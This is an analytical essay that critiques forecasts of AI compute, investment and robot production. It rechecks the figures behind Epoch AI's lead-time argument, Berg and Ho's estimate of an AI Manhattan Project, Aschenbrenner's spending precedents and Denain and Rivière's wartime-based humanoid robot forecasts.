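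The first forecast underestimated both capacity and shortages, because demand grew even faster than supply. During a bottleneck, customers want more than factories can make, but output may still be doubling every year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the outlook to 2031 using historical growth, supply bottlenecks and announced data centres, but it draws heavily on Dean's earlier work. Any agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

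The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if they do nothing. The delay comes from policy rather than a shortage of factories, so data on compute growth can test only the assumption that 2030 was feasible.

That assumption is open to several objections. Investors would have to keep funding expansion before AI had earned back its cost, and a financial crash could stop the build-out even if factories could continue. If funding could grow only 23% a year, for example, and chips delivered 26% more computation per dollar each year, the amount of compute added each year would grow about 1.55x a year. Shortages of memory, packaging or grid connections could also last for years. If expansion then depends on robots to build factories and power stations,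 those robots would have to work reliably on sites full of unfamiliar problems, and companies would still need permits and raw materials.

These risks are partly linked, which makes the scenario somewhat easier to defend. AI that could automate its own research would probably earn enough to keep investors interested, and it might also speed up work on robots. Existing bottlenecks also have not prevented rapid growth so far. The objection about robots seems the strongest, because skill at AI research does not directly show that a machine can handle the physical problems of a factory. Even if it could, a new factory would take years to build.

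### Longer lead times for larger clusters

Epoch AI argues that AI companies' compute will grow more slowly as their projects get larger. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but an expansion costing hundreds of billions of dollars may require new chip factories.

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
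| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they build in stages and check whether each has paid off. The evidence comes from chip deliveries and construction projects. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten the delays, but cites no wartime production figure.

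Its main example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute and was growing that about 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The five-year delay depends on investors waiting for each expansion to finish before they approve the next. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or not quite two tenfold steps, so by the rule of thumb the lead time itself would be less than two years longer. But if investors wait, the first 2.2-fold expansion takes a year, and each later one takes four months longer than the one before, reaching a trillion dollars takes about nine years instead of five. By the end, compute is growing only about 1.3x a year, close to Davidson's guess for chips. If companies order the next expansion before the last is ready, the projects overlap and much of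 the delay disappears.

Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as it estimates, and that better tests of AI's economic value might let investors decide sooner. Some projects also move much faster than usual, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days rather than the typical one to two years. Power may be harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates from past experience that power plants above 3 gigawatts take about five years, though Epoch AI expects government backing to change that considerably.

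The argument applies to a lab's total compute, so the compute used for training runs could grow faster for a time. Epoch AI thinks labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

### Construction times and growth rates

Construction times and growth rates limit output in different ways. Suppose an industry's only factory makes 100 machines a year and demand surges. In one case, the industry's output can grow by at most 25% a year. In the other, new factories take three years to build, and companies order nine at once, each the size of the existing one.

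| Year | Growth limited to 1.25x a year | Three-year construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 100 |
| 3 | 195 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 244 | 1,000 |

Construction time prevents any growth for three years but doesn't limit how much capacity arrives afterwards. That amount depends on how many factories companies can build at once, which depends on the supply of money, equipment and trained workers. The growth limit allows some expansion immediately but restricts how much can happen every year.

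Getting an annual multiplier from a construction time therefore requires another assumption. Davidson assumes that the world can double its chip factories in the two to five years it takes to build one, as if the staff of each existing factory could help set up one more. This gives his 14–35% a year, and he considers it aggressive. If each factory could help set up two more, the total would triple in the same time, and the range would be 22–55% a year. GATE converts similar construction times into a cost, while Epoch AI treats them as a delay in its lead-time argument.

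American shipbuilding in the 1940s looked more like the right-hand column, because output rose sharply only after many new yards had opened.

Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff is about three years, while Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. A factory ordered at the start of takeoff would therefore open after takeoff had ended, unless AI greatly shortened construction. Extra chips during takeoff would have to come from factories already under construction, upgrades to existing ones, or capacity diverted from other products.

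### Forecasts compared with recent growth

AI compute has so far grown faster than Davidson's or Dean's rates. The table, in millions of H100-equivalents sold, starts from the total implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024. The first column follows those estimates to the end of 2025, then assumes that yearly additions keep growing 2.5x a year, their average pace since 2024. The last column assumes that Davidson's wake-up came at the start of 2025, with the number of chips made growing at his 22% a year and computation per dollar at about 25%. Yearly additions then grow 1.6x a year.

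| End of year | Epoch AI's estimates, then 2.5x growth in additions | Dean's 2.25x growth in the total | Davidson's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026 | 53 | 34 | 27 |
| 2027 | 137 | 76 | 47 |

Dean's forecast was too low for 2025, and would be about a third too low for the end of 2026 if additions keep up their recent pace. Actual growth exceeded Davidson's rates by a wider margin, and better chips explain only part of the difference. The number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter grew nearly 1.6x a year between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, above the 1.5x that would have surprised Davidson.

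This does not show that he was wrong about the whole industry, since AI chips can still take capacity from phones and other products.

The lead-time argument is harder to test with these figures because it concerns individual labs, and its largest predicted delays come later in the decade. Yearly additions have grown more slowly since 2023, but this is weak evidence of longer lead times because growth usually slows as the base gets larger.

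## Estimates of a national AI project from wartime spending shares

In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP (2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027 if the government took charge of AI development and funded it like the atomic bomb or the moon landings. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

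The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, and NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo programme. The same shares of today's GDP come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho take the larger figure. They assume that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, then uses every chip it has bought for a single run of 100 days.

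| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Money for hardware | 80% of the budget | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases | Computation per dollar rises 1.3x a year | Worth $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Computing speed | 2.2e10 FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7e22 FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5e29 FLOP |
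| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | 5.9e28 FLOP |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | Twice as fast | 1.2e29 FLOP |

The result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's computation, which they round to 10,000.

The estimate is described as an AI Manhattan Project, but its budget is based on NASA's share of GDP, which it puts at 0.8%. Using the Manhattan Project's share would halve the result to 5.9e28. The 0.8% covers all of NASA's work, including work unrelated to the moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. It reports that NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, including $3.0 billion for Apollo, which implies a NASA share nearer 0.6%.

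No step in the table uses a production rate. The 0.8% sets the project's budget, and the rest of the calculation assumes the project can buy chips at the going price. That assumption was reasonable for this many chips. An H100 performs about 1e15 16-bit operations a second, so the three-year budget would buy roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, fewer than chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

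### The check against Nvidia's sales

Berg and Ho reach a similar answer without using a historical precedent. They estimate that the United States already had $99 billion of AI hardware, based on Nvidia's revenue in 2023 and 2024, the American share of the world's AI compute and four years of depreciation. Extending the revenue trend adds about $230 billion a year on average. Together these would give the country about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimate is enough for a 100-day run of 3e29 FLOP.

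That last step seems to overestimate the compute. 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.8e29 FLOP in 100 days if they used 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, as the budget calculation assumes. This is still close to the headline figure of 2e29, which lies between the two results.

If American companies were going to spend about $230 billion a year anyway, as the Nvidia calculation suggests, a government budget of $244 billion adds very little money. The gain comes mostly from putting the chips under one organization. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which is worth about a year of progress when training compute grows fourfold a year. The other year of their two-year acceleration must come largely from using the whole pool for one training run, since companies would have used many of those chips to serve customers.

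### The Manhattan Project's yearly spending

The budget calculation assumes peak spending from the first year, but the Manhattan Project took about two years to reach its peak. Brookings lists 1944 as the most expensive year, and 0.4% of that year's GDP is $0.9 billion. This fits the $100 million a month that Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports for the middle of 1944. A note in the Congressional Research Service report dates the peak to 1946, but spending that year was only $0.3 billion, or 0.13% of GDP. That figure is the difference between Statista's total of $2.19 billion from August 1942 to the end of 1946 and the $1.89 billion that Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives up to the end of 1945.

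The remaining billion or so was spent in 1942, 1943 and 1945. Very little of it can have been spent in 1942, because the bomb project still existed mostly on paper late that year, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The project then grew to 125,310 employees within 22 months. Spending was therefore almost nothing at the start of 1943 but high by the start of 1945, so the estimates below assign the larger part to 1945. The GDP figures come from Moneyzine, a personal finance site.

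| Year | Estimated spending | Share of GDP | Same share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $0.02 billion | 0.01% | $4 billion |
| 1943 | $0.35 billion | 0.17% | $53 billion |
| 1944 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| 1945 | $0.6 billion | 0.26% | $80 billion |
| 1946 | $0.3 billion | 0.13% | $40 billion |

Applying Berg and Ho's formula to these budgets gives much smaller training runs. The last column shows how far ahead of schedule each run would be at the end of 2027, if the largest run would otherwise have grown fourfold a year from Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

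| Budget | Three-year total | Training run | Ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's peak share every year | $732 billion | 1.2e29 FLOP | 19 months |
| Manhattan Project's peak share every year | $366 billion | 5.9e28 FLOP | 13 months |
| Manhattan Project's shares for 1943–45 | $255 billion | 4.2e28 FLOP | 10 months |
| Manhattan Project's shares for 1942–44 | $179 billion | 3.4e28 FLOP | 8 months |

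A project that followed the Manhattan Project's spending from its start would thus perform less than a third of the computation in the original calculation. The slow start matters less than it appears from the totals, because most of the money is spent later, when a dollar buys more computation. The uncertain split between 1943 and 1945 matters even less, since dividing the money equally between those years would raise the bottom row only to 3.7e28.

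Assuming a full budget from the start can reasonably be defended, because a government in 2025 could have taken over clusters that companies were already building, whereas the Manhattan Project had to create an industry. The evidence for this defence comes from Nvidia's order book. The wartime record is evidence against the assumption, and the Congressional Research Service notes that funding for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose rapidly and then fell rapidly.

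The two projects also differ in what they spend money on. By Wellerstein's account, 73% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to plant and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. One of his readers points out that no amount of money could have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941, because nobody was making it. Berg and Ho's project spends 80% of its budget on finished hardware from existing suppliers. If it needed more chips than those suppliers could make, it would also have to pay for factories.

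### Chip supply, prices and delays

Berg and Ho acknowledge several of these problems. A government is most likely to start such a project during a crisis, and if that crisis were a war over Taiwan, it would threaten the supply of Nvidia's chips, most of which are made there. They add that war would give the government more reason to push hard. Even so, chips could be scarce just when funding is easiest to get, and an estimate based on a share of GDP cannot account for that.

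These estimates also leave out the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices. With a fixed budget, the size of the run is inversely proportional to the price of chips. If prices doubled, the 1.2e29 run would shrink to 5.9e28, and the project would lose six months of its lead. The adjustment costs in GATE represent the same problem.

Some delays would remain however much the government spent. Developers usually train a series of smaller models to find faults before attempting a very large one, and each run has to finish before they can learn from it. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more work than expected. The national project they describe would have to increase training compute about 500-fold in two and a half years, which leaves little time for intermediate steps.

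They are more optimistic about electricity. They estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and that new gas-fired plants due in 2027 could supply 8.8 gigawatts. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its equipment orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used a top wartime priority rating. However, their power estimate assumes that chips working at 40% of peak speed draw 40% of their rated power, and real chips usually draw considerably more. At full power, the chips would need about 18 gigawatts, twice what the new gas plants could provide.

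### War borrowing and railways in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the world's yearly investment in AI would pass $1 trillion by 2027, or about 3% of American GDP. He assumed that investment would roughly double each year from about $150 billion in 2024. Writing a year before Berg and Ho, he drew on a wider range of spending precedents than they did, but used them to show that a country could afford such a sum.

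He notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo, at 0.4% of GDP each, were too small to help much as examples. His better examples were British railways in the 1840s and government borrowing in the world wars. American borrowing in the Second World War exceeded 60% of GDP, which he converts to more than $17 trillion today. Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100% of GDP.

These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with a yearly rate of investment, because the railway figure is a ten-year total and the borrowing was spread over a whole war.

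| Precedent | Published figure | Approximate share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.8% in the peak year | 0.8% |
| British railways, 1841–50 | 40% over ten years | 4% |
| American borrowing, Second World War | Over 60% in total | 15%, if spread over four years |

Even after this adjustment, borrowing was about five times the rate of AI investment that Aschenbrenner predicted. But the money also paid for soldiers and supplies. A government at war can raise taxes and ration goods to free up resources, while a company has to persuade lenders that it will repay them. The railways are the closer comparison because private investors paid for them in the hope of a return.

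Aschenbrenner also cites China, which has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, and suggests that AI investment above $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AI greatly raised economic growth. China's figure covers all investment, including housing, roads and factories, so AI investment could reach that share of GDP only by displacing nearly all other investment.

The speed of his projection does not come from any of these precedents, but the railways and the wars are adequate evidence that spending $1 trillion a year is possible.

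### Capital spending in 2026

Private spending has since overtaken the budgets in Berg and Ho's estimate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments that year. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

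The Earthbound Report's *On AI and the railroads* (2026) puts an earlier figure of $670 billion at 2.1% of American GDP. At that ratio, the newer forecasts come to about 2.3%, nearly three times NASA's peak share and almost six times the Manhattan Project's.

Some of the four companies' spending goes on warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, so it isn't all American spending on AI. But if just 35% of it went on AI in the United States, the companies would still match NASA's peak share, and 18% would match the Manhattan Project's. The total also excludes spending by other AI companies, as well as running costs such as wages and electricity, which the government programmes had to cover.

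Shares of 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP are no longer usable as an upper limit on AI spending, and they were never good evidence of one. The Manhattan Project took about 1% of federal spending in its peak year, while the government was also paying for a war that cost more than a hundred times as much. The project's managers did not aim for a fixed share of GDP. The Congressional Research Service reports an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, against an eventual cost of $2.2 billion.

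The shares could still indicate how much a government might be willing to spend on a single project. But a government that spent 0.8% of GDP today would spend only about a third as much as the four companies combined. To build a larger training cluster than any of them, it would have to pool their chips or concentrate its own money on one site. Pooling would be very effective, because Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would be only a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2027 if yearly additions keep growing at their recent pace.

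Aschenbrenner's forecast has been too low so far. He expected global AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, which is well below the four companies' capital spending. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre operators. That would be about 3.5% of American GDP, close to the railway precedents. American railway construction peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and a bust followed.

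A new limit of 5% would be no better founded than 0.8% was. The companies' ability to keep raising money constrains spending more directly. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

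## Epoch AI's 2026 forecast of robot production

Unlike Berg and Ho, who took a budget from history, Denain and Rivière take a growth rate. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand for them jumps. If output then grew as fast as weapons output did in past wars, the world could make 10–30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Their separate estimate from factory construction and gearbox supply suggests 5–10 million a year is plausible.

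### Robot output in 2025

The forecast starts from current output and its growth between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts each doubling time into an annual multiplier.

| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0x |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x |
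| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2x |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3x |

The humanoid figure is close to Bank of America's prediction of 18,000 for the year, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. But Denain and Rivière don't trust the growth rate. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. IEEE Spectrum calls the market "almost entirely hypothetical". Quadrupeds are better evidence because companies already use them for inspection and security, and basic models cost only about $1,600.

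Denain and Rivière also extend current trends to 2031 and get 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures appear to be cumulative totals, although most of their other figures are for yearly output. If drone output doubles every 33 months, it would reach about 73 million a year in 2031, while the total built by then would be roughly 330 million, close to their 312 million. The 75 million humanoids are therefore not comparable with the 10–30 million a year in the demand-shock forecast.

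### The six demand shocks

To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière collected six cases. They calculated the speed-up in each case by dividing the annual multiplier after the shock by the annual multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.24 |
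| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.45 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.19 |

FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4, for Soviet tanks, to 2.2, for American fighters. It describes these figures as an acceleration of growth rates, but they are ratios of yearly output multipliers. The yearly growth of fighter output rose from 25% to 180%, so the multiplier rose 2.2-fold, from 1.25 to 2.8, while the percentage growth rate rose about sevenfold.

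Synthetic rubber is above the range and drones are below it. Denain and Rivière say that the range covers the most comparable cases, but don't explain why these two are less comparable. One could reasonably leave out rubber because making a chemical in bulk is quite different from assembling a machine. That the rubber industry started from almost nothing is a weaker reason, since humanoid production is starting from almost nothing too. Leaving out drones is harder to defend, because they are the only robots among the six cases.

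The omissions make the range much narrower, since the speed-ups for all six cases run from 1.2 to 4.65. They do not obviously bias the middle of the range, because the median of all six is 1.72, close to the figures for American tanks and artillery shells.

Artillery shells may also be a poor match because some of the 1.7x growth in American and European shell production may have come from restarting idle production lines, which robot makers lack. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* attributes Russia's first increases in ammunition output, in 2022 and 2023, mainly to restarting idle capacity.

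### From 200,000 humanoids to 10–30 million

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will slow from its current pace before the shock, until it doubles every nine months. That is an annual multiplier of 2.52x. By the end of 2027, factories are making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year. The forecast multiplies 2.52x by the speed-up and applies the result for three years:

| Speed-up | Annual multiplier after the shock | Growth over three years | Yearly output at the end of 2030 |
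|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52x | 16-fold | 3.2 million |
| 1.4 | 3.53x | 44-fold | 8.8 million |
| 2.2 | 5.54x | 170-fold | 34 million |

The last two rows round to the published 10–30 million. The same calculation gives the study's 15–60 million quadrupeds, starting from 500,000 a year.

The starting point of 200,000 looks reasonable. According to Live in the Future, Morgan Stanley projects that China will ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. If global output doubles every nine months and reaches an annual rate of 200,000 in December 2027, factories would make about 130,000 that year. Subtracting China's 100,000 leaves about 30,000 made in the rest of the world.

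The assumed nine-month doubling time matters more than the wartime speed-up. It alone produces 16-fold growth in three years, and the speed-up multiplies that by 2.7 to 10.6. Most of the forecast growth therefore comes from a guess about how fast humanoid production would have grown anyway. With a doubling time of a year, the same speed-ups would give 4.4–17 million humanoids. With the current doubling time of six months, they would give 35–136 million, even if production still started from 200,000.

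### Copying or scaling the wartime growth rates

The other two ways of applying a wartime rate, copying the multiplier and scaling the continuous growth rate, give very different results. The next table shows each case separately, again starting from 200,000 humanoids a year and a multiplier of 2.52x.

| Case | Copy the multiplier | Apply the ratio | Scale the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | 20 million | 320 million | No result |
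| US fighter planes | 4.4 million | 36 million | 72 billion |
| US tanks | 18 million | 17 million | 16 million |
| Artillery shells | 1.0 million | 16 million | No result |
| Soviet tanks | 1.4 million | 9.7 million | 130 million |
| FPV drones | 0.5 million | 5.4 million | 320 million |

Applying the fighter and tank multipliers, which range from about 1.9x to 4.5x a year, gives 1.4–18 million humanoids. The lower end makes little sense as a forecast for a demand shock, because humanoid output is already growing 2.5x a year and would reach 3.2 million without one. Higher demand is no reason to expect growth to slow to the pace of Soviet tank production.

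Scaling gives an absurd result for fighters. Their continuous growth rate rose 4.6-fold, and the same rise for humanoids would multiply output by 71 every year. By the end of 2030, factories would be making almost nine humanoids a year for every person on Earth. Scaling also ranks the cases strangely. Drones had the smallest speed-up by ratio, but the drone case yields more humanoids than either tank case because drone output was growing slowly before the war.

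American tanks are the exception, with all three methods giving 16–18 million. The methods agree because tank output was growing 2.57x a year before the shock, almost the same as the assumed rate for humanoids. Of the humanoid estimates based on wartime production, this one depends least on the choice of method, but it is based on one weapon and on a period when the United States had hardly any tank industry.

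### The years behind the multipliers

The table of demand shocks gives no dates, which matter because wartime growth varied so much from year to year. Denain and Rivière keep the underlying data in a separate notes document, which also covers more distant comparisons such as satellites, weight-loss drugs and products in short supply during the Covid pandemic.

The 4.47x figure for American tanks roughly matches their average annual growth from 1940 to 1943, although output barely rose in 1943. It is a fair guide to the total increase over three years, which is how the robot forecast uses it, but it would badly overstate growth in a fourth year. Denain and Rivière say the faster rates can last for years as long as demand remains strong. The tank figures offer limited support for this, though it is hard to tell how long growth could have continued because the government lowered its tank goals.

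The fighter figure is harder to match. American fighter output grew an average of 2.2x a year from 1940 to 1944, so 2.8x probably describes a different period. Using 2.2x instead, while keeping the 1.25x from before the shock, reduces the speed-up from 2.24 to 1.76. The highest humanoid forecast would then fall from 36 million to about 17 million. No other case within the forecast's range has a speed-up above 1.74, so the upper half of the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of years for fighters.

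### Drone production in Ukraine

The table's drone row shows growth of 1.32x a year, which doesn't fit the study's own account of the war in Ukraine. Denain and Rivière describe FPV drone production starting in artisan workshops and rising to more than 2 million a year. *Industrial Scaling*, a personal web page about Ukraine's drone industry, puts Ukrainian output at a few thousand in 2022, more than 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, output grew about 20-fold a year between 2022 and 2024. At 1.32x a year, it would have reached about 8,700 in 2024.

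The row probably measures drones of all kinds, despite its label. In the study's estimates, world drone output doubles every 33 months, or grows about 1.29x a year, which is close to the table's 1.32x. Ukraine's 4 million FPV drones were a quarter of the 16 million drones made worldwide in 2025, if that total includes them. Without them, world output would have grown about 1.17x a year since 2022. A huge increase in one kind of drone can therefore raise the growth rate of the whole category only modestly.

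Correcting the label would not give forecasters a more useful number. A 20-fold yearly increase from a few thousand units mostly reflects the small starting point, so it is a poor guide for a product already made in the hundreds of thousands. A better comparison is growth from 2024 to 2025, when Ukrainian output roughly doubled. Dividing that 2x by the 1.11x in the table gives a speed-up of 1.8, well within the authors' range.

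The war also affects the drone forecast. Denain and Rivière expect that drones and wheeled robots could reach 150–600 million a year after a demand shock. For drones, they apply the speed-up to growth between 2022 and 2025, which already includes the effect of the war, so they count one shock as part of normal growth and then add another. Using 1.11x as the growth rate before any shock would reduce the result to about 100–390 million, though that may be too cautious, since military demand could continue alongside the new civilian demand.

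According to *Industrial Scaling*, the number of drone makers in Ukraine grew from about ten to roughly 500 in three years, helped by state grants they received through a public marketplace. Many small firms could start quickly because FPV drones are simple enough to assemble without a large factory. Humanoid robots are much more complicated, so their makers probably can't avoid the delay of building production lines.

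### Factories and gearboxes

The study's other estimate starts from those production lines. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. New factories elsewhere usually take two years or more. In the West, converting an existing car plant could be quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles, although switching between types of car is easier than switching from cars to robots.

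To estimate how much factory space robots would need, the authors use RoboFab, a plant belonging to the American company Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it reaches 60% of this:

6,000 humanoids / 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the figure is believable. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, which Epoch AI compares to 20 very large Tesla factories.

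But RoboFab currently makes only 150–500 robots a year. The estimate assumes that it will become 12 to 40 times as productive without expanding. This is possible, since Ford's Willow Run bomber plant improved by more than that between its first and second years, but the factory would still have to raise its output after the building is complete.

Finding workers seems easier. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories for 10 million humanoids would take about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. RoboFab is expected to employ 500 people. At the same number of workers per square foot, the factories would need almost 800,000 people to run them, though Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need fewer workers per square foot. Even 800,000 is well below the 2.1 million people who worked in the American aircraft industry in 1943.

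Most parts are also plentiful. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The problem is precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into a slower and stronger one. A humanoid in the study's parts list needs six planetary reducers, mainly for load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. Current output would support:

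3 million planetary reducers / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but the estimate assumes that no other industry gets any of these parts. The limit would be lower for more elaborate robots. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. They add that warehouse work may not need such capable hands.

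The authors expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock. With such a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, which would support 5–15 million humanoids. Reducers do not require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chip making, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily to undercut established Japanese suppliers. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site that worked with the authors on robotics questions, is that Chinese makers will have about 67% of reducer shipments by the end of 2030, though only 11 people had contributed.

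McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says that suppliers of many critical humanoid parts are still at an early stage of readiness for large-scale production. This supports treating parts as the main constraint, but leaves open how quickly suppliers could expand. The main text of Epoch AI's study doesn't calculate the 10- to 30-fold increase from construction times or machine-tool supply. Achieving that increase over three years would require output to grow 2.2–3.1x annually, a range that includes the wartime growth rate of American fighter production. The parts-based estimate therefore still depends on a guess about how fast industry can expand production of parts such as gearboxes.

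Quadrupeds make the shortage worse because they also use planetary reducers, about four each. Epoch AI's central forecasts for the end of 2030 are 5–10 million humanoids and 8–15 million quadrupeds a year. Making both would take 62–120 million planetary reducers, or 21 to 40 times current output. The expected increase in output would cover the lower figures but not the upper ones, even if every reducer went to these robots.

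Denain and Rivière consider more than 300-fold growth in humanoid output plausible by 2030. SpaceWar reports that an outside study, led by Princeton University chemical engineer Anthony Ku, projects that humanoid and quadruped output will grow as much as 100-fold by the late 2030s. Ku's study is mainly about the raw materials that robots would require, so the difference probably reflects assumed demand more than what factories could produce.

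### Why the two estimates differ

The historical method gives higher numbers for every type of robot, but the gap is much smaller for drones.

| Robot type | Historical method | Clearly achievable | Plausible with rapid expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

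All figures are yearly output at the end of 2030. The last two columns come from the estimate based on factories and parts. Denain and Rivière add that more than 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well.

Much of the gap between the historical estimate for humanoids and the estimate from factories and parts comes from the first year. The historical method applies the faster growth rate as soon as demand rises, but the factories for that growth do not yet exist. Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production. If humanoid output kept growing at 2.52x in 2028 and sped up only in 2029, the historical method would give 6–15 million humanoids instead of 9–34 million. The lower range is close to the estimate from factories and parts. If output did not grow in 2028, the historical method would give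 2.5–6 million.

Drones fit this explanation because their production can expand without large purpose-built factories. The historical method therefore leaves out less delay, and its range covers the figures the authors consider plausible.

Whether the historical method should include an extra delay depends on when the wartime averages begin, and those dates are missing. An average that begins when governments placed their orders already includes the slow period before new factories opened, so delaying the robots' growth by another year would count that period twice. An average that begins when the factories opened leaves that period out. The difference can be large. American merchant ship production, for example, grew fastest only after many new yards had opened. The gap between the two robot estimates is therefore a reason to check the dates. It doesn't show that industry can no longer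 match wartime growth, particularly as the lower estimate assumes similar growth in reducers.

### Whether the historical cases are too fast or too slow

Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Robot production might grow faster than these cases suggest, because a robot that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table. Companies would have enormous sums to spend and strong reasons to solve every shortage quickly.

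This argument has some force, since money can pay for several factories at once or for expensive ways to save time. But demand in the Second World War already exceeded what industry could supply, and American factories still missed their aircraft and tank targets. Once every factory is at full capacity, more demand raises output only if it gets new capacity built sooner.

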